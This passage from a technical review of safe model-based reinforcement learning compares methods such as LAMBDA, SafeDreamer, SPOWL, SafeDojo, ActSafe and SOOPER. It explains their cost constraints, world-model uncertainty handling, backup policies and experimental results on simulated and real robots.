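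Real policies change more gradually, but λ can still oscillate as the cost crosses the limit. LAMBDA and one version of SafeDreamer add a squared penalty, (μ/2)(J_c − d)², so that a rise in predicted cost affects the policy immediately instead of one update later. In both systems this cost comes from the model, so λ can rise before the robot makes real mistakes, but only if the model predicts them.

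### LAMBDA: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of training with an estimate of model uncertainty. An ensemble of world models would take a lot of memory, so the paper's algorithm, LAMBDA, trains only one. It records how the network's weights vary during training, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws weights from it to get several plausible models.

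LAMBDA simulates the same policy in each of these models, then uses the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost, even if they come from different models. Suppose five models predict rewards of 11, 12, 14, 15 and 18, and costs of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 31. LAMBDA uses a reward of 18 and a cost of 31. If the budget is 25, it therefore raises λ, even though the average cost of 21.2 is within the budget. This encourages the robot to try behavior whose reward is uncertain, but to avoid behavior whose cost is uncertain.

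The highest of a few samples can miss the worst case. If one plausible model in ten predicts a violation, five samples have only a 41% chance of including one that does. The samples can also all be wrong in the same way, as can the networks in an ensemble.

LAMBDA was tested on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A simple "Point" robot, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and hitting anything else incurs a cost. The number after a task's name indicates its difficulty. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and LAMBDA's cost limit was 25 per episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the robot could spend up to 2.5% of its time in unsafe states. LAMBDA received only 64-by-64-pixel images from the robot's point of view.

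LAMBDA was the only method to meet the budget on all six tasks. It trained for 1 or 2 million steps, depending on the task, while the model-free methods it was compared with trained for 10 million, or 100 million on Doggo. On three of the tasks, LAMBDA earned as much reward as a version without the safety term. It failed to learn the box-pushing task, and As and colleagues attribute this to how little of the scene the robot can see. A version that averaged over the models was less safe and earned less reward.

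During training, however, LAMBDA's average cost per step was similar to that of the older methods. It caused less harm overall mainly because it needed fewer steps. As and colleagues describe safety during learning as an open question, and suggest building knowledge of unsafe states into the model in advance.

### SafeDreamer: planning with a cost limit

SafeDreamer is designed to keep cost close to zero. One version trains a policy in imagination, much as LAMBDA does. Two others replan at every step, and one of these also uses a Lagrange multiplier.

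The planner draws many sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy trained only to maximize reward, and runs each in the world model. If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, it keeps the ones among them with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. It then draws new sequences similar to the ones it kept and repeats the process. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final selection.

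Since the limit applies to a whole episode, the planner scales up the cost of its short plan. One unsafe step in a 15-step plan corresponds to about 67 in an episode of 1,000 steps, ignoring discounting. With a limit of 25, the planner would reject this plan as long as it had enough safe alternatives. But it could still accept a plan that ends one step before a collision, because the scaled cost leaves out everything after the plan's last step. The cost critic covers later steps, but its estimates can be wrong, which is why Huang and colleagues use both estimates.

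On five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, SafeDreamer without planning earned about as much reward as LAMBDA after 2 million steps, with 94.3% less cost. The best version of SafeDreamer depended on the task. When obstacles moved, the robot earned more reward with planning, probably because it could respond to predicted movements at once. In the box-pushing task, only the version without planning learned the best strategy, which is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box.

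The quality of SafeDreamer's world model also affected safety. Changing the weight of the image term in training, or the size of the internal state, greatly changed how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost. This is consistent with the survey's concern that hazards can be lost when images are compressed.

### Accurate on average, wrong about the obstacle

If an obstacle fills 20 of the 4,096 pixels in an image, a model that reproduces everything except the obstacle gets 99.5% of the pixels right, but a robot that relies on it may drive into the obstacle. Researchers call this objective mismatch. The model is trained to be accurate on average, even though only a few places in the image may affect the planner's choice. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found that a model's accuracy at predicting the next step need not correlate with how well the robot performs.

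Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, respond to the mismatch by not reconstructing observations. Their system, SPOWL, learns an internal state that only has to predict later internal states, rewards, costs and long-term totals. Its inputs are measurements such as distances to nearby objects, and the researchers leave images for later work. When they added a decoder to reconstruct these measurements, safety did not improve and rewards fell.

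This seems to conflict with SafeDreamer, where reconstructing images mattered for safety. The difference may come from the inputs, since distance readings already contain a hazard's position, while a model that uses images must learn to locate the hazard, and rare costs provide little training signal for that. Without a decoder, a model trained only to predict reward and cost may also fail to represent hazards that the cost doesn't cover.

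SPOWL also compares each plan with the current policy instead of using a fixed cost limit. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so predicted costs are high and hardly any plan meets a strict fixed limit. The robot then explores too little to improve. When Latyshev and colleagues raised the fixed limit, violations increased steeply. In SPOWL, if the policy's imagined sequences have an average return of 10 and an average cost of 4, a plan with a return of 11 and a cost of 3 qualifies, but one with a return of 15 and a cost of 5 does not. The limit tightens as the policy becomes safer.

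SPOWL's plans are only three steps long, so before acting it also compares the planned action with the policy's action. It carries out the planned action only if the critics expect that action to bring at least as much reward and no more cost. More than 60% of its actions came from planning.

The researchers compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer, several model-free methods and TD-MPC2, a similar planner that ignores safety. All of them used measurements instead of images. The table shows the results after 5 million steps:

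| Task | SPOWL, return / cost | SafeDreamer, return / cost | TD-MPC2, return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
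| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SafeDreamer's zero-cost results are less impressive than they look, because a robot that never leaves its safe starting place has no cost, and SafeDreamer earned almost no reward on several tasks. On AntGoal1 it could not start collecting data, because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and AntGoal1 episodes can end sooner. The comparison may also understate SafeDreamer's performance, since Huang and colleagues had found that it matched an agent without safety constraints on PointGoal1 when it used images.

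By the end of training, SPOWL's cost was about 95% or more below that of TD-MPC2 on every task, but over the whole of training it was only 57% to 83% lower. On PointGoal1, SPOWL's average training cost was 0.0133 per step, which adds up to about 66,500 over 5 million steps. SafeDreamer had a lower training cost than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, but still accumulated about 80,000 on PointGoal1. These methods offer a low expected cost after training but no guarantee against failures during it, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early on.

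### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

A robot can avoid the harm its early mistakes would cause if it makes them all inside a learned model of its environment. *SafeDojo* (June 2026) applied this idea to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return motor commands. It started with OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on collision-free demonstrations. Its world model was Wan 2.2, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, retrained to show what a robot arm's next eight movements would look like.

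Two smaller networks evaluate the imagined video. One estimates from each frame whether the task is complete. The other, the safety head, takes the world model's current internal state and the next eight actions, and estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. If an attempt of 240 steps includes eight steps with a contact probability of 0.9 and no risk otherwise, its cost is 0.45. Averaging over all 240 steps would give only 0.03, making the collision easy to miss.

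The program simulates 16 attempts at the same task. For each attempt, it calculates how many standard deviations the reward (A_r) and the cost (A_c) are above the group's average. It then makes attempts with a high value of A_r − ηA_c more likely, where η is the Lagrange multiplier. An attempt with an A_r of 1.5 and an A_c of 2 scores 1.1 if η is 0.2, so the policy learns to repeat it, but −0.1 if η is 0.8, so the policy learns to avoid it.

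The budget is 0.2, and each update changes η by 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and the budget. If η starts at 0.2 and the average cost stays at 0.5, three updates raise η to 0.215, 0.230 and 0.245. Since the cost cannot exceed 1, no update can raise η by more than 0.04. Training took only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value mattered a great deal. On one task, the arm succeeded without a collision in 38% of tests with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The researchers had to try several starting values to find a good one, so η needed tuning by hand, as the block-stacking arm's penalties did.

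They tested SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 16 tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. All training used level I, where the obstacle is close to the object. In level II, it is further away but in the arm's path. The other methods were AEGIS, which filters the actions with a geometric safety rule; PPO, which ignores safety; SafeVLA, which learns under a cost limit without a model; and WMPO and WoVR, which train in a world model but ignore safety. The researchers also tried every method on real robot arms, with ten attempts at each of five tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that completed the task, followed by the percentage that did so without touching the obstacle:

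| Method | Level I | Level II | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1 / 39.0 | 52.1 / 43.4 | 20 / 10 |
| AEGIS | 32.4 / 28.5 | 33.1 / 30.5 | 18 / 16 |
| PPO | 54.1 / 39.9 | 52.1 / 43.3 | 36 / 14 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 / 45.0 | 56.5 / 49.5 | 40 / 36 |
| WMPO | 60.6 / 44.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 | 52 / 18 |
| WoVR | 50.6 / 37.6 | 50.1 / 44.0 | 66 / 22 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 / 53.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 | 76 / 70 |

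The real-robot result is the most striking, though each figure is based on only 50 attempts. In simulation, SafeDojo's advantage comes more from completing tasks than from avoiding collisions. Averaged over the level I tasks, it avoided all contact in 73% of attempts, compared with 71% for SafeVLA and 82% for AEGIS, which often failed to finish the task. SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, while WoVR trained one for each group of four, which may have put WoVR at a disadvantage.

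### Someone has to supply the accidents

A cost predictor detects only hazards that resemble those in its training data. If contacts occur in one step in 1,000, a predictor that always predicts no contact is right 99.9% of the time. Latyshev and colleagues found that this imbalance slows the learning of cost and makes early predictions too optimistic. SMBPO avoided the problem because an engineer gave it a formula for unsafe states. Such a formula is harder to write for images, because nobody knows in advance which numbers in the model's internal state represent an obstacle.

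In Safety Gym, the simulator labels every step, but the robot has to run into hazards to produce examples of unsafe steps. SafeDojo uses 1,500 simulated recordings for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. By comparison, one SafeVLA policy made 4,282 unsafe attempts during training. SafeDojo's data from real arms consists of only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so all of the safety head's examples of collisions came from simulation. The labels record only whether the arm touched something, so the safety head can't distinguish a light brush from a hard blow.

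People can also judge accidents imagined by a world model. In July 2026, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues described a method called DROPJ in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* and tested it on a simulated racing car. They first trained a world model on recordings of 600 drives. A person then drove inside the model for about five minutes and left the road on purpose. Afterwards, the person watched pairs of short clips from these imagined drives and said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better.

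The answers train a reward model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

p = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

When both clips are safe and the person prefers the first, the program trains p towards 0.75, which corresponds to R₁ − R₂ = ln 3, or about 1.1. When only the first clip is safe, it trains p towards 1, which no finite difference reaches, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Safety therefore counts for more than driving style. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that such a reward model prioritises safety, but it shows only that safety answers influence training more strongly, and it gives no upper bound on how often the car will fail.

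The best model needed 500 answers, or about 66 minutes of a person's time. The car using it left the road significantly less often than cars using models trained on preferences alone, but it earned less reward because it slowed down in bends. A car trained with a second person's answers never touched the grass in ten test drives. An ordinary model-free learner earned about a third more reward, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

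The method depends mainly on correct answers about unsafe clips. When the researchers falsified these answers, the car's performance began to break down at an error rate of 10% to 15%. The car still drove well when they falsified 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. The two people disagreed on only 2% of the unsafe pairs that both answered, but they skipped many others because the clips were ambiguous or the model produced unrealistic images.

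Kazantzidis and colleagues describe training as completely safe because the car learns only in the model. This claim does not account for collecting the recordings, which have to include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. The car's ability to recognise danger also depended on what the recordings had shown. The car still drove acceptably when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but its driving became much worse when they changed both.

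ActSafe addresses how to stay safe while the model is still learning, a question that As and colleagues left open. Some of its experiments use images as input.

### From a good prediction to a safe robot

Wang and colleagues argue that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a robot is safe. They trace failures through six stages, from the data and the internal state to prediction, planning, action and later updates, and attribute each failure to the first stage that went wrong. If a robot hits an obstacle, the collision alone does not show whether the model missed the obstacle, the planner failed to act on a correct warning, or the brakes reacted too late.

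They also separate four levels of evidence: whether the model predicts correctly, whether it leads to good plans, whether the robot behaves safely in tests, and whether it stays safe over long use and through updates. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. On new simulated data, for instance, SafeDojo's safety head ranked a step with contact above a step without contact 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. On the task that the researchers used to choose η, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, but the arm still touched the obstacle in 28% of attempts in the simulator. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the budget in imagination does not show that the robot meets its safety constraint in use.

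The survey proposes checking whether a prediction error would change a decision that matters for safety. For example, a missing obstacle could make a dangerous plan look like the best one, while the wrong shade of sky usually would not change the decision. This test is more informative than average accuracy, but its result applies only to the plans and situations that the researchers examine.

Tests of behaviour also have limits. The evaluations of LAMBDA and SafeDreamer average over ten episodes at a time, and those of DROPJ use ten drives. A robot that fails in one episode out of four has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a failure. The survey's fourth level calls for evidence that the tests of these systems did not measure, such as how quickly a robot recovers from a fault and whether an update makes it less safe.

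## ActSafe and SOOPER: exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

An agent learns most in unfamiliar states, but its model predicts danger least reliably there. Dyna-SAuR keeps the agent where the model is certain, which gives it little reason to explore. ActSafe and SOOPER, two algorithms developed mainly at ETH Zurich, judge reward by the best outcome consistent with the data and cost by the worst, as LAMBDA does with a handful of sampled models. Both need at least one safe policy to start from.

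Suppose a delivery robot must keep its expected cost per trip to 5 or less. Its usual route earns 10 points and costs at most 2 under every model that fits the data. A short cut across an unfamiliar yard could earn between 8 and 30 points and cost between 1 and 9. The robot uses the optimistic estimate of reward, 30, but the pessimistic estimate of cost, 9, so it may not take the short cut yet. It may drive along the edge of the yard, which earns 6 points and costs at most 4. The data from there might narrow the cost of the short cut to between 1 and 4, and the robot could then try it.

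A robot that seeks only reward never gets that far, even if it is optimistic. The usual route always scores higher than the edge, so the robot never collects the data that would let it use the yard. It needs another reason to go to the edge, and the two algorithms provide one in different ways.

### ActSafe: explore first, earn later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, split learning into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task. It looks for a safe policy that leads through the most uncertain states:

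maximise E[ Σₜ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ] over policies π in Sₙ and models f in Mₙ

Mₙ is the set of models that fit the data after n episodes, σ is the model's error bar, and Sₙ is the set of policies that count as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent starts to maximise reward but still chooses policies only from Sₙ.

Berkenkamp's certified region consists of states, but Sₙ consists of whole policies. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

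P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any model in Mₙ, and D is an upper limit on how much higher the cost of π could be than that of π′. Suppose the budget d is 25 and a safe policy has a worst-case cost of 18. A variant whose cost could be up to 5 higher joins the set, but one whose cost could be up to 9 higher does not. If new data lower the worst case from 18 to 15, the second variant joins too. The agent therefore benefits from reducing its uncertainty about policies it already considers safe.

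As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. They also prove that after finitely many episodes the agent finds a policy within ε of the best one it can reach through a given number of expansions. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a non-empty initial set of safe policies, and smoothness and complexity limits like those in Berkenkamp et al.

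The guarantee is impractical to obtain. The required number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of their length, and D is extremely strict. For example, with episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the dynamics, D is already 10 if two policies choose actions that differ by a millionth at each step. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is difficult to implement.

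ActSafe's practical version omits D. It accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within the budget, and approximates that worst case by adding the networks' disagreement, multiplied by a tunable setting λ, to the predicted cost. It also trains the policy with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the predicted cost approaches the budget. When the researchers replaced the barrier with LAMBDA's solver, the agent exceeded the budget during learning, so some of ActSafe's safety comes from how it trains the policy.

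### A safe record after an unsafe warm-up

ActSafe used Gaussian processes to explore a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each. The pendulum had to turn no faster than 6 radians per second, and the cart had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe stayed within both limits throughout learning. A version that planned with only the mean prediction broke them, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either of the others achieved.

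The experiments with camera images used Safety Gym with the same budget and episode length as LAMBDA's. The agent first collected 200,000 steps with no penalty for cost, because As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained neural network. This is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but it amounts to 200 full episodes. After the warm-up, ActSafe had much lower costs than a version of SafeDreamer, an older model-free method and LAMBDA, though it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The experiment shows that an agent can keep learning safely once there is an acceptable way to collect the first data.

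Using a simulator is one such way. In another test, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, and the researchers then changed the motor's strength or the floor's damping. The full method coped with the change, but a version without pessimism or the barrier did not always stay safe.

Seeking uncertainty helped most when rewards were rare. When As and colleagues changed three Safety Gym tasks so that the robot received little or no reward until it was close to its goal, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued reward alone, and it exceeded the budget only once. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, the safety limit seemed to speed up learning. ActSafe explored enough in 1 million steps, while OPAX failed with 1 million and succeeded with 1.25 million. The researchers attribute the difference to OPAX having a larger space to explore, much of it useless for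 the task.

### What exploration costs in lost reward

Researchers measure the price of learning as regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best safe policy from the start. Over N episodes, the cumulative regret is

R(N) = Σₙ ( J_r(π*) − J_r(πₙ) )

where π* is the best policy within the budget and πₙ the policy in episode n. Suppose the delivery robot's short cut is really worth 25 points. Each trip on the usual route then loses 15 points and each trip along the edge loses 19. A robot that never explores loses 15,000 points in 1,000 trips. One that spends 20 trips at the edge and then takes the short cut loses 380.

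ActSafe's theorem limits simple regret, which counts only the shortfall of the final policy, so it allows any amount of lost reward during the first stage. A delivery robot could spend many trips in that stage exploring a dead-end corner of the yard. Wendl and colleagues raise the same objection to ActSafe as to Berkenkamp's method, and also criticise it for using computation and data to learn an exploration policy that is no use for the task.

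*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on a simulated pendulum, giving ActSafe either three or five episodes of pure exploration. The paper's method, SBSRL, maximises reward from the first episode but requires each episode to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. It reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either number of exploration episodes.

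### SOOPER: when the backup policy takes over

Wendl and colleagues presented SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The method also pursues the task from the beginning. It keeps a cautious policy in reserve and lets the learning policy act as long as the cautious one could still finish the episode within the budget.

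The cautious backup policy can come from a simulator or from logged data. With a simulator, Wendl and colleagues train the policy on many variants of the simulated robot and add to the cost wherever the variants predict different next states. With logged data, they fit a model and penalise the policy for going where the model is uncertain. In both cases, the policy learns to avoid situations that its developers could not simulate reliably.

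Before each action, the program estimates what it would cost to take that action and then follow the backup policy:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( cₜ + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

The sum starts with the proposed action a in state s, and the learned model's mean prediction supplies the later states. The term with λ charges for uncertainty at every step. The agent takes the action if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where t is now the current step of the episode, and costs so far carry the same discount. Otherwise the backup takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

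Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and discounting is negligible. For one action, the model predicts a further cost of 2.5, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 1.0. The pessimistic total is 6 + 2.5 + 1.0 = 9.5, so the agent takes the action. A less familiar action has the same predicted cost but a penalty of 1.7. Its total is 6 + 2.5 + 1.7 = 10.2, which exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes over. If later data reduce that penalty to 0.8, the total falls to 9.3, and the agent may try the action in the same situation.

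The safety argument is the same as for predictive filters, except that SOOPER already has an escape policy, the backup, and only needs to estimate its cost. If the first proposal fails the test, the backup, which is assumed to be safe, controls the whole episode.

The penalty replaces a search for the worst model. Finding that model exactly is intractable, so Wendl and colleagues calculate how large λ must be for the penalised cost to exceed the worst case:

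λ = C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √q) β/ν

C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the kernel, q is the number of state variables, β scales the model's error bars, and ν is the standard deviation of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and ν = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An error bar of 0.001 at a single step adds almost 6 to the estimated cost, more than half of a budget of 10. Until its model was extremely accurate, an agent with this λ would hand over to the backup almost immediately.

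### Why imagined rollouts end at the handover

SOOPER trains the learning policy on imagined rollouts, as MBPO does. When the pessimistic cost in a rollout reaches the budget, the rollout ends and the learning policy receives one last reward, a cautious estimate of the backup policy's future reward from that point.

Suppose a rollout reaches this point and the backup would earn at least 12 more points. If a more careful route within the budget would have earned 20, the learning policy learns to take it, but if the best such route earns only 8, it learns to let the backup take over. SOOPER's final reward needs no constant like SMBPO's C because it is an estimate of what the backup would earn after the handover.

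This turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The learning policy only has to maximise reward in an environment where some rollouts end early, so any standard algorithm can train it, and no Lagrange multiplier is needed to balance reward against cost. The policy can also try dangerous actions inside the model, because the switching rule checks the actions it proposes on the real robot.

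SOOPER encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. For the delivery robot, a bonus of 5 would raise the edge of the yard from 6 points to 11, just above the score of the usual route. As the robot learned about the edge, the bonus would shrink and the robot would stop going there. Uncertainty also raises the pessimistic cost, so the robot seeks unfamiliar places only while it has enough budget left to retreat.

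Wendl and colleagues tested a version in which rollouts do not end at the handover to the backup. On the cart-pole and a simulated race car, this version could not learn that its proposals would trigger the backup, and it failed to reach the best safe performance. The full method used its backup less and less. Another variant, SafeCRPO, used an algorithm for constrained problems to train the policy directly on predicted costs. It stayed safe because it used the same switching rule, but it learned more slowly and collected less reward.

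### What the two theorems promise

Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It requires the following:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. Wendl and colleagues say that some other kinds of noise with rare extremes would also do.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, and the dynamics satisfy the bounded-norm assumption of Berkenkamp et al.
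- The model is calibrated in every episode.
- The backup policy meets the budget under every model that was plausible before learning began. In every state, its true expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best policy.

The safety proof uses only the first half of the last condition. The second half concerns what the agent can learn. For example, a backup might be able to stop a car only from low speeds, while the best policy takes a bend safely at high speed. The backup would skid at that speed, so the switching rule never lets the car go that fast, however accurate the model becomes. Wendl and colleagues note that in such cases SOOPER converges to the best policy from which the backup can still take over safely.

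Theorem 2 limits the cumulative regret. Up to a constant factor,

R(N) ≤ Γ^(7/2) √N

Γ is the information capacity from the section on Berkenkamp et al., here for about N log N measurements. The proof splits the lost reward into two parts, one from planning with an imperfect model and the other from handing over to the backup when the best policy would have been safe. Both shrink as the agent collects data.

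If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would multiply the limit on total regret by 10, so the limit on average regret per episode would fall to a tenth. But if Γ doubled over the same period, the limit on total regret would grow by a further factor of 11, and the limit on the average would no longer fall. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

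The constant factor can also be enormous. One part of it grows exponentially as the backup's actions become less random, because the proof uses that randomness to relate the backup's actions to those of the best policy. For two motor commands between −1 and 1, and a backup whose commands have a standard deviation of 0.2, this part contains e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. The bound shows that the agent eventually learns, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how long that takes.

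### From five simulated tasks to a real car

In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process and also learns the reward and cost. Nobody has shown that the ensemble's error bars satisfy the theorem's calibration condition, so the method's safety in practice has to be judged from the experiments.

The first test covered five simulated tasks, including the cart-pole, a walking humanoid and a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each backup policy in a simulator that differed from the test environment. The car's training simulator, for example, left out the forces between tyres and ground. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, another method that relies on a backup policy, and with two standard algorithms for constrained problems. All the methods started from the same policy. Over five runs per method, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning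 on all five tasks. Its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. The paper reports these results only in charts.

SOOPER also stayed within its limit on a cart-pole task with image inputs, though a pretrained encoder had compressed the images. In another test, the backup policy was learned from 2 million logged steps of a robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. SOOPER improved on that policy without exceeding the limit and achieved higher reward than the other methods.

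SOOPER still met its limits on all five tasks when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to the commands, which range from −1 to 1. The backup policies had trained without such errors.

The backup helps with learning as well as safety. One test halved the radius of the goal, making it harder to find. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned quickly. A method that started from the same policy but used simple braking as its backup was safe but learned more slowly. Two versions that trained their policies from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

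The hardware experiments used a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. The backup policy came from a physics-based simulator. In five separate runs, SOOPER's cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and by the end the car earned about twice as much reward as under the backup.

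A second set of five runs used a backup policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, roughly ten minutes of data. SOOPER again improved on the backup while meeting the constraint. Training the backup on recorded data reduces the need for a simulator but does not remove it, because the policy that drove the car during the recordings came from the simulator.

The cost in these experiments was the car's kinetic energy while it was in contact with a tyre, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. Brushing a tyre slowly therefore incurred a much lower cost than hitting it at speed. Vignola and colleagues later used a similar set-up with a budget of 15, chosen to allow minor contacts. So "safe" here means that the car avoided serious collisions on average, though it could still touch obstacles.

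### How much pessimism is enough

Since β is not known for the neural networks, the theorem's formula can't be used to set λ, and the user has to choose it. Wendl and colleagues tested different values on the cart-pole. With higher values, the agent met the constraint more reliably and lost little performance, while lower values brought higher rewards. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best. When the bonus was too small, the agent failed to find better safe policies, and when it was too large, the agent spent too long exploring. As with UPSi's settings, tuning these values by trial and error is harmless only in a simulator.

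Vignola and colleagues argue that ActSafe and SOOPER are often too cautious and that their exploration bonuses need careful tuning. SBSRL instead samples several plausible models, as LAMBDA does, and requires the policy to stay within the budget in each one.

For this to guarantee safety, at least one sampled model must be close to the truth everywhere. The number of samples that the proof requires is

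M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−q(B²/2 + φ)))

where B limits the complexity of the dynamics and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.01, a system with two state variables needs about 100,000 models, and one with four needs more than 2 billion. The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five neural networks. Vignola and colleagues call the formula a worst-case bound and say that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They also state that the neural-network version does not inherit the guarantee.

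The experiments compared SBSRL with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each. SBSRL stayed within its limits in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On the real car, SBSRL stayed within its budget, while a version that used only the networks' average prediction incurred higher costs during training. The car comparison supports the case for pessimism, though it rests on three runs per version.

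### If the backup or the model is wrong

SOOPER has no alternative if its backup policy is unsafe. Suppose the cost budget is 10 per episode but the backup incurs a cost of 13. If the model predicts this correctly, every proposal may fail the test, and the agent then runs the backup for the whole episode and exceeds the budget. More data would make the estimate more accurate, but the agent could still only choose between the proposal and the backup. Someone therefore has to establish that the backup is safe before learning starts. If the backup comes from a simulator, this requires knowing how far the simulator can differ from reality.

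An overconfident model can let a dangerous action pass the test even if the backup is good at the start of an episode. Suppose the cost so far is 6, the model predicts another 2.5, and the networks agree so closely that the penalty adds only 0.3. The total of 8.8 passes. But if the action leads onto ice, where the backup incurs another 7, the episode's total is 13.

The running total of real costs gives some protection. If the model underestimates many small costs, such as those from repeated scrapes against a wall, the total rises faster than expected and the backup takes over earlier. The total does not help with a single crash that uses up the whole budget, because the agent measures the cost only after the crash.

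Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee limits only expected cost, not what happens in each state or episode, so SOOPER can meet its budget and still have collisions, like the warehouse cart. The simulated results also average over 128 episodes at a time, so a few episodes with very high cost could go unnoticed.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99, a robot that collides at every step from step 230 onwards, at a cost of 1 each time, has a total discounted cost of 9.9, which would satisfy a budget of 10. This did not happen in the experiments, which measured costs without discounting, but Theorem 1 does not rule it out. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both leave safety limits for individual states to future work.
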